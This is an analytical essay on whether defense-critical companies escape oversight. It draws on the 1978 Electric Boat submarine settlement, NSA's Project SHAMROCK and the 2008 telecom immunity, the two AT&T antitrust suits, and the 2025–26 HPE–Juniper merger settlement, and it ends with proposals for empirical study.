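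The Navy and General Dynamics treated $843 million as the loss the company would suffer if it finished the submarines at the existing price. *The 1978 Navy Shipbuilding Claim Settlement at Electric Boat* (1984), a report by Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how they divided it. The Navy raised the contract price by $125 million to cover the claims, which left $718 million. General Dynamics absorbed half, $359 million, and the Navy paid the other half under Public Law 85-804, which allows contract relief in the interest of national defense. The two sides would share the next $100 million of overruns equally, and General Dynamics would pay for anything beyond that.

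The $125 million matched what the Navy's own claims examiners had recommended after months of study. That amount alone would have left General Dynamics with a loss of $718 million, which the national defense payment cut in half. The Navy also promised to pay $300 million of the money immediately, which saved the company about $125 million in interest, according to one calculation cited by the Congressional Research Service.

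General Dynamics still lost heavily on the contracts for these 18 submarines. Costs rose past the sharing limit, and by July 1983 GAO estimated the company's loss at $487 million. But its submarine business as a whole was profitable, and the company stayed in it with the government's help.

### What a customer can do to one of two suppliers

The Navy had considered alternatives to the settlement, which are listed in GAO's *The Secretary of the Navy's Proposal To Modify the SSN-688 Ship Construction* (1978). It could have moved the unfinished submarines to other yards, declared the company in default, asked a court to order it to keep working, or bought the yard and hired someone else to run it. GAO reported that none of these was feasible and that the settlement appeared necessary to keep construction going. Only one other American company, Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia, built nuclear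 submarines.

William Proxmire, a Wisconsin senator known for attacking government waste, did not accept this. Public Law 85-804 gave either house of Congress 60 days to reject a commitment above $25 million, and Proxmire introduced a resolution to do so. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *S. Res. 555 and S. Res. 556 to Disapprove Pending Ship Claims* (1978) records his argument that the Navy was giving in to a threat to stop work, which would encourage other contractors to make the same threat. The loss estimate came from General Dynamics, which had reason to inflate it. The Navy admitted that the company could absorb the whole loss without going bankrupt, and its shares were selling close to their high for the year.

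Senator Howard Cannon of Nevada replied that bankruptcy was irrelevant because the country needed the submarines and a lawsuit could take ten years. Proxmire said Navy leaders had testified that a judge would make the yards keep building. Cannon doubted this and cited Litton, another shipbuilder in a similar dispute. A court had ordered Litton to continue but made the Navy pay 91 percent of the costs in the meantime. Under Litton's proposed settlement, the Navy would pay about 75 percent. Proxmire answered that the court's order was temporary and that a trial might have returned much of the money.

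Neither side could prove its case, because nobody tried the alternative. Cannon's argument does show that Electric Boat's power came from holding 15 unfinished submarines that no one else could readily complete, and from being able to outwait the Navy. Proxmire's resolution did not stop the settlement.

Three years later the Navy did much better in a second dispute with the same yard. In March 1981 Vice Admiral Earl Fowler told Congress that faulty welds and inferior steel had delayed the submarines, and called the workmanship "shocking". Electric Boat's general manager, Takis Veliotis, blamed Navy designers and inspectors, and announced that the yard would seek up to $100 million to cover repairs to its own bad welds, arguing that the Navy had agreed to act as its insurer.

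Navy Secretary John Lehman answered by holding back new orders. He took three attack submarine contracts out of competition and gave them to Newport News. He also declined to order a ninth Trident, the large missile submarine that only Electric Boat was building, and said in September that the yard would not get it until it dropped its first insurance claim. Electric Boat set the claim aside the next day. Lehman later admitted that he had demanded Veliotis's removal as a condition of further contracts. By February 1982 Electric Boat had the ninth Trident and two more attack submarines. GAO's *The 1978 Navy Shipbuilding Claim Settlement at Electric Boat* (1982) confirms that the yard also gave up its right to seek payment for the defective work.

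The Navy had the same two suppliers in 1978 and 1981, but the first dispute concerned unfinished submarines and the second concerned new orders. A buyer can withhold the next order from a supplier that wants it, but it cannot easily take back a half-built submarine. The number of suppliers is therefore a poor guide to a customer's power unless one also knows how much unfinished work the supplier holds. Even in 1981, the Navy's threat to withhold orders had limits. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complained that the Trident had a single source and said officials were looking for other yards, including foreign ones, but they did not find one in time to strengthen the Navy's position.

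### Rickover and the fraud inquiry

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear ship program, was the Navy's most persistent critic of the shipbuilders. Before the 1978 settlement, he warned superiors and a congressional committee that Electric Boat's claims might be fraudulent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Rickover says sub yards gouging US on overruns* (1981) reported that he accused the country's two submarine yards that year of knowingly bidding low and recovering the difference through claims, and that he urged Congress to let the Navy build its own submarines.

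Rickover was also compromised. General Dynamics had given him gifts over the years, including a $695 pair of diamond earrings, according to Time's *Overrun Silent, Overrun Deep*. He admitted taking them but denied ever favoring the company. The record mostly supports his denial, since he set off the investigation. But an inspector who works for the customer and deals with one contractor for decades is easier to win over than one from an agency that buys nothing.

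The Navy referred Electric Boat's $544 million claim to the Justice Department in February 1978, four months before settling it. GAO's *Information on Three Investigations by the Department of Justice Into Navy Shipbuilding* (1985) describes how the case proceeded. In July 1980 a department attorney recommended indicting General Dynamics. A review committee reached no clear result, the grand jury's term expired, and a second grand jury took over. That October another memorandum recommended prosecution, but in December the deputy chief of the fraud section recommended against it. In 1981 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) proposed charges against Electric Boat and two individuals. The department declined to prosecute on December 18, 1981, about two weeks after the time limit for fraud charges had run out by its main calculation.

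The contract for the ninth Trident followed three weeks later. Despite the timing, no one has produced evidence that the Navy asked for leniency, and the attorneys' disagreement began before Lehman took office. Stephen Trott, the assistant attorney general who later defended the decision, said some of the claims rested on "inventive and farfetched theories" but that the department had found no clear evidence of intent to defraud.

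A grand jury indicted Veliotis in 1983 for taking kickbacks from a subcontractor. From Greece, where he had fled, he offered prosecutors documents and secretly recorded conversations with company executives, and the Justice Department reopened the case in 1984. It closed the case again in 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Reportedly to Drop Case Against General Dynamics*, officials had some evidence that the company falsified information about schedules and costs. But the Navy, which oversaw the company as its customer, had not relied on that information and had gone along with the company's conduct, so prosecutors could not identify a victim. Veliotis also refused to testify unless prosecutors dropped the kickback charges, and they doubted that a jury would believe him.

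Fraud requires that someone was deceived. If the buyer knows that a bid is unrealistic but signs anyway, because it wants the submarines and expects to settle the price later, the government may lose its best case against the supplier. A civilian regulator would not have had this reason to accept the bid, because it would not have needed the submarines. The supplier is protected even if no prosecutor does it a favor, so this is easy to miss.

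The Electric Boat case is still weak evidence that irreplaceable companies escape punishment. GAO looked at three shipbuilders that the Navy had referred for possible fraud, and the Justice Department prosecuted none of them. One was Newport News, the other submarine yard, but another was Lockheed's Seattle shipyard, which did not build submarines. In the Lockheed case, the FBI reviewed thousands of documents and conducted about 600 interviews before the department declined to prosecute. Complicated shipbuilding claims may just make poor criminal cases. GAO could not settle the question for Electric Boat, since it did not examine the case files after the department reopened that investigation.

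### Many auditors, few measures of effect

Electric Boat still faced auditors. The Navy kept a supervisor's office in Groton. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks contractors' bills for the Pentagon, reviewed the yard's requests for payment and by the end of 1981 had questioned $66.7 million of costs on the two submarine contracts. Congress also ordered GAO to review whether the company spent the relief money on the right submarines and made no overall profit on them. Electric Boat twice asked for these reviews to end. GAO refused, but it removed cost estimates for individual submarines from its 1982 report after the company called them proprietary.

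The heaviest scrutiny came in 1985. Congressional investigators found that General Dynamics had billed the Navy for executives' flights and, once, for boarding a dog at a kennel. Weinberger froze payments to the company for overhead, and 20 auditors spent a month examining its accounts. They concluded that the government had overpaid the company by $244 million since 1973, and the Pentagon recovered the full amount. In May, Lehman suspended two of the company's divisions, including Electric Boat, from new contracts and fined the company $676,283 for its gifts to Rickover.

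Few ordinary manufacturers face anything similar, which supports the procurement lawyers' view. But the penalties were light compared with General Dynamics' military business, which brought in about $8 billion in contracts in 1986. The Pentagon's inspector general recommended barring three top executives from government work. Lehman rejected that for the time being and expected normal relations to resume within weeks if the company did not fight. John Dingell, the Michigan congressman whose subcommittee had investigated the bills, said the punishment did not come near "the wrath rained down" on smaller contractors.

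The auditors were also limited to checking whether the government owed each dollar, and Pentagon negotiators often overruled their objections. In 1985, GAO told Congress that the negotiators had eventually disallowed less than half of the overhead bills that auditors questioned at 11 leading contractors. The audits did not cover whether the yard was getting better at building submarines. GAO later reported that, by the Navy's own estimates, every contract for this class of submarine awarded to Electric Boat after the settlement had exceeded its target cost or was on course to do so.

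Forty years later, GAO has found the same gap on a larger scale. Electric Boat and Newport News are still the only yards that build nuclear-powered ships for the Navy, and the government now pays to expand them and their suppliers. GAO's *Shipbuilding and Repair* (2025) put spending on the shipbuilding industrial base at more than $5.8 billion from fiscal 2014 through 2023, with another $12.6 billion planned through fiscal 2028. The money went into buildings, equipment, training and contract incentives. The Navy had not fully established measurable targets for this spending, so nobody could tell how much it had increased shipbuilding. The Navy's shipbuilding budget has nearly doubled since 2004 after inflation, yet the Navy expected to have no more ships in fiscal 2026 than in 2003.

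In April 2026, Shelby Oakley, a GAO director, testified to Congress that the Defense Department had put more than $10 billion into the submarine industrial base and did not know how much more it would need (Oakley 2026, *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding*). The department had also failed to take key steps to oversee some of the costliest projects, such as documenting how it monitored them. As of June 2025, the yards were building about one attack submarine a year, half the Navy's goal, and the two delivered in 2025 were each more than three years late.

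GAO counted 90 recommendations it had made since 2015 on how the Navy buys ships, 60 of which remained unaddressed. GAO can publish findings and embarrass officials, but it cannot withhold payments. The Navy can withhold them, but it needs the submarines.

The public sees only part of the findings. GAO's 2025 report leaves out details of companies' workforces, buildings and subcontracts that the companies considered sensitive. It also leaves out some information from Bath Iron Works, a destroyer builder that did not answer requests to clear it for release. A 2026 study of submarine maintenance has a public and a nonpublic version. The public one gives the cost of delays, but Baird Maritime's *US Navy incurred over $3b in additional costs* notes that it omits material the Defense Department deemed classified or sensitive, including how often attack submarines are available for operations.

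### Project SHAMROCK

The Navy at least had a reason to distrust its shipbuilders, since they were asking it for money. Intelligence agencies wanted communications companies to give help that the law did not clearly allow, and they had little reason to look for fault in the companies that gave it.

During the Second World War, military censors had access to international telegrams. In August 1945, with the war ending, Army officers asked the three main international telegraph companies, RCA, ITT and Western Union, to keep supplying copies. The executives worried about breaking the law, because the Communications Act of 1934 restricted the disclosure of private messages, but they agreed. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic eavesdropping service, took over the arrangement, known as Project SHAMROCK, after the agency was created in 1952.

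The telegraph companies had private assurances from the government, but no public act designated them as part of the country's defenses. In December 1947 James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, told company executives that their help was vital to national security and that the government would protect them from prosecution and exposure, but that he could not promise this for later administrations. His successor, Louis Johnson, renewed the assurance in 1949. The Church Committee, the Senate panel led by Frank Church of Idaho that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, found no later assurance, though the companies continued to help for another quarter century.

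At first the companies handed over paper copies and microfilm. In the 1960s they began storing messages on magnetic tape, and couriers carried the tapes to NSA headquarters in Maryland, where technicians copied them and sent them back. Computers could then search every message for listed names and terms. The lists came from several agencies and at times included American antiwar and civil rights activists. The committee found that in the program's last years, analysts selected about 150,000 messages a month for review.

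No judge approved SHAMROCK, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the civilian regulator of the telegraph business, did not police it. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended the program in May 1975, after congressional investigators had begun their work. That November, Senator Frank Church disclosed the companies' role at a public session over the Ford administration's objections, and called SHAMROCK probably the largest interception program affecting Americans ever undertaken. In 1977, a Justice Department task force recommended against prosecuting anyone.

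The telegraph companies are the clearest case of scrutiny disappearing instead of moving elsewhere. Electric Boat's customer audited the yard and sometimes punished it, but the telegraph companies' customer took part in the conduct that needed examining. For thirty years, that customer was almost the only outsider that knew about it.

Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. It required the government to get an order from a special court, which meets in secret, before wiretapping people inside the United States for foreign intelligence. People monitored illegally could sue. A telephone company was protected from lawsuits if it had a court order or a written certification from the Attorney General that the law did not require one. This gave the companies a reason to ask for paperwork, which would make them a check on the agencies.

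### Hepting v. AT&T and the immunity of 2008

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect some communications without orders from that court. *The New York Times* disclosed part of the program in December 2005. The following month the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in *Hepting v. AT&T*. The foundation's main witness was Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, who described equipment that copied internet traffic and sent it to a locked room in an AT&T office in San Francisco.

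The government joined the case and asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that a trial would expose state secrets. In July 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker refused. He ruled that the government had already admitted too much about the program for its existence to be a secret, and that AT&T could not reasonably have believed that surveillance on the scale alleged was legal. Dozens of similar suits ended up in the same court.

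Civilian regulators failed to find out whether telephone companies had given the NSA customers' call records. When members of Congress asked the FCC to investigate, its chairman, Kevin Martin, replied in May 2006 that the commission could not do so because it had no access to classified information. Officials in several states, including New Jersey, Missouri and Maine, tried to question the companies, but the Justice Department sued to stop them.

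Congress settled both the lawsuits and the state inquiries in the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. A court had to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified, for example, that the company had not provided the alleged help, or that it had acted on a written request stating that the President had authorized the program and that officials had determined it to be lawful. The judge had to accept a certification if substantial evidence supported it, and the government could submit that evidence in secret. The act also barred states from investigating or penalizing companies for helping intelligence agencies.

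Supporters argued that the companies had relied in good faith on official letters at a time of national danger, and that they would hesitate to help the next time if Congress left them exposed to lawsuits. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which had read the letters, reported that all but one stated that the Attorney General had found the program lawful. The exception relied on the President's counsel. Opponents replied that Congress had written the certification rule in 1978 for just this situation, and that the lawsuits were the public's best chance of learning what had happened. The Senate rejected an amendment to remove the immunity by 66 votes to 32.

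Walker upheld the immunity and dismissed the customers' cases in June 2009. The federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed in December 2011, holding that Congress had not given its lawmaking power to the Attorney General or denied the customers due process. It stressed that the customers could still sue the government, and on the same day it revived one such suit, *Jewel v. NSA*. The Supreme Court declined in 2012 to hear the customers' appeal. *Jewel* lasted another decade and ended without a ruling on whether the surveillance was legal, after the courts accepted that they could not decide that question without exposing state secrets.

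The act of 2008 required the inspectors general of the agencies involved to review the program. In a summary published in 2009, they criticized how few officials had known about it and how thin its early legal review had been. But they reviewed only the agencies, and most of their findings stayed classified for years. Nobody outside the government ever publicly examined what the companies had agreed to do.

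The telephone case also fits poorly with the usual explanation for a shield, that the government cannot threaten a company it cannot replace. Several competing telephone companies took part. Qwest, a regional carrier, refused to hand over call records, according to the lawyer for its former chief executive, and the program went on without it. The companies were protected because they had done what the government asked, so a verdict against AT&T would also have been a verdict on the President's order. Something similar, though milder, happened when the Navy's acquiescence spoiled the fraud case against General Dynamics. The shield was also narrow, since state commissions continued to regulate telephone service and no one suggested that AT&T could now overcharge its customers.

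### The evidence that would settle it

Two cases cannot show how often any of this happens. Better evidence is within reach, at least for companies whose work is not secret.

A researcher could test Dingell's complaint that small contractors suffer more by looking at every contractor that auditors or inspectors caught breaking the same kind of rule. The test would compare penalties for companies that were the only qualified source of some product with penalties for companies that had rivals. It should measure each penalty as a share of the overcharge or of the company's defense sales, because a fine that ruins a machine shop barely affects a shipbuilder. If designation protects companies from penalties, sole suppliers should pay less for the same offense. If oversight only changes hands, they should have more audits and similar penalties.

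Such a study would have to account for company size, because sole suppliers tend to be large, and large companies have better lawyers and more auditors, who find more violations. Comparing the same company before and after it lost its last rival would help. If its penalties fell after the rival closed but its violations did not, the lack of another supplier would be the most likely reason.

Federal procurement rules allow an agency to give new work to a suspended or barred company if the agency's head finds a compelling reason and the agency puts it in writing. A count of those findings, sorted by whether the company had competitors, would also show how often the government's need for a supplier overrides punishment, as would the share of questioned costs that negotiators later allow. GAO measured that share for leading contractors in 1985 but did not separate sole suppliers from the rest.

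None of these figures would show whether military scrutiny replaces civilian scrutiny. Testing that would require comparing workplace safety and environmental regulators' inspection and penalty records for defense plants with those for similar plants that do no defense work. Many of these records are public.

Surveillance is harder to assess because the companies' conduct is secret. The most useful evidence would be how often carriers have challenged or refused a government request since 2008, and how the secret court ruled. The immunity rested partly on the argument that companies need protection to cooperate. If carriers almost never object, that would suggest the protection also removed their reason to ask whether a request is legal.

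## Does national security protect a dominant company? AT&T and telecoms mergers

The Justice Department sued to break up AT&T in 1949 and again in 1974. Both times the Defense Department urged it to drop the case because the military depended on the company. AT&T stayed intact after the first suit but agreed to a breakup in the second. Neither case involved the DPA's antitrust defense. AT&T's protection, if it had any, came from being a contractor and the main carrier of military communications.

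During the Second World War, the government had an open policy for such conflicts. In 1942 President Roosevelt approved an arrangement under which the Justice Department postponed antitrust cases that would hinder war production. Congress also suspended the time limit for bringing charges, so the delay would not let companies escape prosecution. The policy depended on the emergency ending. The Cold War had no end in sight, so asking to postpone a case until the danger passed could amount to asking to drop it.

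### The suit of 1949

AT&T's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, which AT&T also owned. On January 14, 1949, the Justice Department charged that the two had monopolized the making and sale of telephone equipment. It asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide it into three companies, according to *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*, a chapter of the online *History of Computer Communications*. It also asked that AT&T be required to buy by competitive bidding and license its patents to anyone who applied.

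Some evidence favored AT&T. California's utility regulator had just found that Western Electric charged 45 percent less than the average independent manufacturer. But competition might have lowered its prices further. In 1955 the Justice Department asked the FCC for advice on the case. Bernard Strassburg, a staff lawyer at the FCC, drafted a reply admitting that the commission could not tell whether Western Electric's prices were as low as they would be in a competitive market. He also hinted that the commission lacked the resources to do its job. The commissioners cut both passages before sending the reply.

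By then AT&T was doing a great deal of weapons work. Western Electric built missiles, and the company was about to receive a large contract for SAGE, a network of radars and computers to warn of Soviet bombers. Since 1949, the year the Justice Department sued it, AT&T had also managed Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that engineers nuclear weapons.

Robert Lovett, defense secretary during the later part of the Korean War, pressed the Justice Department to postpone the case. His successor, Charles Wilson, wrote to Attorney General Herbert Brownell on July 10, 1953, urging him to drop it. Defense officials argued that separating Western Electric from AT&T and then breaking it up would damage an organization they needed for urgent work.

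AT&T seems to have written the argument it benefited from. Harold Greene, the federal judge who heard the second case, cited evidence that Wilson's letter "was actually prepared by AT&T", according to *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983), a study of the breakup by an Army colonel at the National Defense University. Greene also described how Brownell had used the Defense Department's opinions to support his own view that "a way ought to be found" to get rid of the case. Congress was suspicious much earlier. The House Antitrust Subcommittee, under Emanuel Celler of New York, investigated how the Justice Department settled antitrust cases and published its *Report of the Antitrust Subcommittee* (1959) three years after the AT&T settlement.

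AT&T drafted the letter that Wilson signed, so it cannot count as an independent judgment by the customer. It may still be accurate. Wilson may well have believed it, and AT&T knew better than anyone how its laboratories and factories worked together.

The letter also probably did not change Brownell's mind. Private talks between AT&T and the Justice Department had begun in April 1953, three months before Wilson wrote. Stanley Barnes, the new head of the Antitrust Division, had inherited 144 active cases and wanted to settle as many as he could. His officials let AT&T know that they might give up the breakup but needed something in return to avoid looking soft on monopolies. The defense argument gave them a respectable reason for a settlement they already wanted.

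The settlement, announced on January 24, 1956, was a consent decree, which a judge approves and can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric. In exchange, AT&T could sell only regulated communications services, and Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment that AT&T's own telephone system used. The decree exempted anything the government wanted to buy, so the missile business could continue. AT&T also had to license its existing patents free of charge and later ones for a reasonable royalty.

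### What the free patents did

The patents covered much more than telephones. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, had invented the transistor, and its scientists worked on many things a telephone company would never sell. *History of Computer Communications* doubts that the decree changed much, because AT&T already licensed its patents fairly freely and had spread knowledge of the transistor.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) tested this in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. Inventors usually have to cite the earlier patents they build on, so later citations give a rough count of the inventions that follow from a patent. The researchers compared citations to Bell's patents with citations to other companies' patents that closely matched them, for example in age and technical field. A general boom in electronics would have raised citations to both groups, whereas an increase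 for the Bell patents alone would point to the decree.

Innovation that built on Bell patents rose and stayed higher. A 2017 version of the study by Watzinger and colleagues put the increase at 17 percent and found that young and small companies accounted for most of it. Free licensing therefore mattered, even though the company had been fairly generous before.

The increase occurred only outside telecommunications. A small electronics firm could use a Bell patent to build a product and sell it to anyone, and the decree kept AT&T out of its market. A maker of telephone equipment could use the same patents, but it had few customers because AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric. The Justice Department had sued over that arrangement, and the defense argument had helped to preserve it.

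The study shows that the compromise worked well in markets outside the lawsuit but did not increase innovation in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. It does not show how much innovation a breakup would have produced there, or whether a breakup would have delayed any missiles.

### The second suit and the Pentagon's objections

By the early 1970s the main threat to AT&T's monopoly came from companies that wanted to sell long-distance service. Every long-distance call had to begin and end on a local line, and AT&T owned most of those. MCI, the best known of the new companies, complained that AT&T had refused to connect its calls, then connected them badly and overcharged for it. Some MCI customers had to dial 22 digits to make a call. In November 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T, Western Electric and Bell Labs for monopolizing telephone service and equipment.

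This time the Defense Department worried mainly about the network, which carried the orders that controlled American nuclear forces. AT&T alone planned it, set its technical standards and rerouted calls when a line failed. On February 21, 1981, the new defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wrote to Attorney General William French Smith of his "deep concern" about reports of a settlement. He asked the Justice Department not to accept any breakup that would disrupt facilities essential to military command. He soon told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he had urged Smith to dismiss the suit altogether. His deputy, Frank Carlucci, confirmed that position in a letter of April 8 to William Baxter, the head of the Antitrust Division.

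Baxter answered at a press conference the next day. He said he would take the Pentagon seriously, "but I do not intend to fold up my tent and go away". He admitted he had not known about Weinberger's letter. A day later he issued a milder statement, saying it was entirely possible to enforce the antitrust laws and keep the defense network intact. He also promised to "litigate it to the eyeballs".

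Defense officials then wrote a fuller study, dated June 30, 1981, with help from AT&T and other companies. They argued that a breakup would have "a serious short-term effect, and a lethal long-term effect" on the country's ability to rely on the network, because separate companies would have little reason to plan together. AT&T's lawyers surprised the court by offering the study as evidence for their side. Greene at first criticized the Defense Department for dealing with the defendant, but after a hearing he admitted the study because he concluded that it reflected views the department had long held.

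The trial continued until January 8, 1982, when the two sides announced a settlement. AT&T would give up its 22 local telephone companies but keep its long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Labs. It would also be freed from the 1956 limits that had kept it out of the computer business. The local companies became seven regional ones on January 1, 1984 (Congressional Research Service, *Restructuring the U.S. Domestic Telephone Industry*, 1984).

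### Replacing one company with a phone number

The settlement did accommodate the Pentagon by requiring the local companies to set up a centralized organization with a "single point of contact" through which the government could reach all of them in an emergency. Without it, an officer who needed a damaged line restored might have had to call several companies and persuade each to go first.

Defense officials found the provision inadequate. In comments of April 20, 1982, they pointed out that the agreement did not define an emergency or give the new office any staff, money or authority over the companies. The Justice Department's 142-page response to public comments devoted about a third of a page to national security. Greene was more receptive. In his August 1982 opinion, he called the office's resources, funding and power to give instructions legitimate concerns, and said he would look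 at them again when AT&T submitted its plan for the breakup. Charles Brown, AT&T's chairman, promised Weinberger that the company would meet the military's needs.

In 1982 President Reagan also set up the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, in which company executives advise the president on keeping communications working in a crisis. The contact point and the committee were meant to get separate companies to agree to the kind of coordination that one owner had been able to order.

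Bolling expected the change to be expensive because the Defense Department would have to hire people to do the planning and engineering that AT&T had done for it, and learn to buy from several suppliers. He also thought that competing companies might eventually give the military better communications than a monopoly had. He finished writing before the breakup took effect, so his account is much better evidence of what the Pentagon feared than of what happened.

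### Why the outcomes differed

In 1953 the Pentagon wrote to an attorney general who wanted to be rid of the case and was eager to agree. When Weinberger wrote in 1981, Attorney General Smith and his deputy both had to stay out of the matter because of past ties to AT&T, which left Baxter in charge and reporting to the White House, according to History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement*. Baxter, a Stanford law professor with firm views about competition, saw the case as a way to extend changes that the FCC had already begun. If Smith had been free of conflicts, Weinberger would have been asking a fellow cabinet member who had the power to grant his request.

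AT&T's interests had also changed. In 1956 it gave up other businesses to keep Western Electric, which was a good bargain at the time. By 1982 computers and telephones were merging, and the limits it had accepted had become a serious handicap. Brown also disliked the alternatives to a breakup. In a discussion published by Columbia Business School, he recalled that each compromise got worse as Congress worked on it. Baxter's staff was also drafting long lists of prohibitions that AT&T called "Quagmires I and II". Once AT&T decided that a breakup was its best choice, the Pentagon was defending an arrangement that the company no longer wanted to fight for.

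The remedy also changed, from the 1949 suit, which targeted the factories that made missiles, to the 1982 settlement, which took away AT&T's local telephone companies but let it keep the factories and the laboratory. Some of this reflected bargaining between Baxter and Brown that had little to do with defense. Still, the government has never forced AT&T to give up the part of its business that built weapons, so the defense argument failed less completely in 1982 than it appears.

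Finally, the Tunney Act of 1974 had given judges a larger role by requiring them to decide whether an antitrust settlement is in the public interest before approving it. Greene invited comments under the law and received more than 600. He then told both sides to accept changes or go back to trial. One change let the local companies publish the Yellow Pages, which would bring in money to hold down the price of basic service. He also read the history of the first case, and wrote that the cooperation among AT&T, the Justice Department and the Defense Department since the 1950s did not inspire confidence that they had acted only for the public. AT&T's success with the national security argument in 1953 had made that argument less credible thirty years later.

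The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. The most likely reading is that a defense argument can secure a settlement when the officials in charge already want one and the company is asking for it. The argument did not stop an official who wanted to continue the case, even when a defense secretary made it publicly.

### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

In January 2024 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells computer equipment to businesses, agreed to buy the networking company Juniper for $14 billion. A year later the Justice Department sued to block the deal. Its complaint concerned the market for wireless networks that offices, hospitals and universities use. Cisco led that market in the United States, HPE was second and Juniper third, and the three together had more than 70 percent of it. Juniper's North American share had grown from 1.7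 percent in 2019 to 10.7 percent in 2024, and HPE had started a program called "Beat Mist", after Juniper's wireless product, to win customers back.

Enforcers measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the sellers' market shares. Ten sellers with 10 percent each produce an index of 10 × 10², or 1,000. If two sellers with shares of *a* and *b* percent merge, *a*² + *b*² becomes (*a* + *b*)², so the index rises by 2*ab*. HPE had about 16 percent and Juniper 10.7 percent, so their merger would add about 2 × 16 × 10.7, or 342 points. The government's expert calculated an increase of 343 points, to 3,874. Under federal guidelines, enforcers presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800.

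The government could still have lost. Courts generally presume that a merger is illegal if it creates a company with at least 30 percent of the market, and the combined company would have had about 27 percent. The main precedent in that court's region involved a 1,607-point increase in market concentration. HPE could also argue that a larger second-place company would compete harder against Cisco.

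The next events are unusually well documented because a group of states later obtained the emails and took testimony. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) describes what happened. In May 2025 the Antitrust Division's lawyers rejected HPE's offer to license some of Juniper's software and sought the sale of Juniper's entire office and campus networking business. On May 21 HPE's chief operating and legal officer and a lobbyist met the deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Pentagon's head of policy. On June 5 Gail Slater, who ran the Antitrust Division, told HPE she disagreed that building "national champions" through mergers would serve national security.

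HPE then appealed to Slater's superiors. Lawyers in the division appear to have taken no further part in the talks and went on preparing for trial, though the government disputes that they were left out. On June 27, less than two weeks before the scheduled trial, the two sides filed a settlement. HPE would license the software and sell its Instant On business, which mainly supplies small companies and had 0.1 percent of the market at issue in the lawsuit.

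Administration officials gave the security argument much of the credit. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), intelligence officials persuaded Attorney General Pam Bondi that the merger would help American companies compete with Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, and keep allies from buying Chinese technology. A Justice Department spokesman told Axios that the department always considers the intelligence agencies' views. A source told Fortune (2025) that officials saw the combined company as a "bulwark" against Huawei in markets it might otherwise dominate.

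If this account is right, the argument did not address the department's claim in its lawsuit that American customers would pay more or get worse products, because the promised benefit was mostly in other countries. A government may reasonably decide that the foreign benefit outweighs the harm at home. But merger law prohibits deals that may substantially lessen competition, and does not call for officials to make that trade. The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, also objected on security grounds, because the merger would leave fewer companies supplying the country's network equipment.

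The department also faced pressure beyond the security argument. HPE had hired three advisers with connections to senior officials, and it offered to promise more than $70 billion of investment in the United States. Roger Alford, Slater's deputy, testified that she told him one lobbyist had threatened to destroy her job if she did not approve the settlement. The department fired Alford and another senior antitrust official, William Rinner, that July. It cited insubordination, but Alford testified that he later learned he had been fired as punishment for objecting to the deal. Slater left in February 2026. It is therefore hard to say whether the intelligence officials changed the outcome or gave a public reason for a decision that lobbying had already produced. The same uncertainty applies to Brownell's use of the Wilson letter.

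### A court review that left security out

Twelve states and the District of Columbia joined the Tunney Act review to oppose the settlement, but Judge P. Casey Pitts approved it on August 12, 2026. He found that HPE should have disclosed its meetings with the CIA and the Pentagon. HPE had argued that these were not "about the settlement", but the act covers any contact relevant to the settlement. The government had also told the public that its only alternative was a trial, although it had considered a much larger sale. Pitts decided that these failures did not justify rejecting the settlement, because the states had by then made the facts public.

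He then asked whether the settlement was better than what would happen without it. He accepted that blocking the merger would have protected competition better, but he could not order the government to go to trial. If he refused the settlement, the department could drop the case, and the merger would go ahead without conditions. Even a small concession was in the public interest compared with that.

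Greene had far more power under the same law. The Justice Department had spent seven years on the AT&T case and AT&T believed that it might go on, so his threat to send them back to trial was credible. Pitts faced a department that no longer wanted to win. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval*, California's attorney general complained that the court had approved the deal "under duress". Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reported that legal experts wondered whether the Tunney Act still had any practical force. The states can still sue to undo the merger themselves.

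Pitts did not consider national security when he weighed the public interest. He looked at competition, as the act directs, and found no evidence in the record of other effects on the public. Officials said security was a large part of why they settled, but nobody outside the executive branch tested whether the merger would take any customers from Huawei. In the 1980s, the Pentagon's claim at least went before a judge who could question it.

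### Separating the defense argument from the merits

A settlement after a defense intervention proves little by itself, since prosecutors often settle weak cases. The order of events is more informative. If the lawyers on a case already thought they were less likely to win before the Pentagon or an intelligence agency called, the merits probably explain the settlement. The defense argument is a better explanation if the lawyers wanted to continue and their superiors changed course only after the call. The HPE record fits this second pattern, but the lobbying happened in the same weeks and could also explain the change.

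A researcher could get around this by comparing mergers with similar market shares and similar increases in concentration, since the index gives a rough measure of how strong the government's case was. The study would compare the fraction of overlapping business the companies had to sell when a defense agency intervened and when none did. Lobbying disclosures would help separate well-connected companies from those whose only advantage was their importance to the military. The study should also include mergers the Pentagon opposed, because a department that can both save and block deals is exercising influence, not simply shielding companies.

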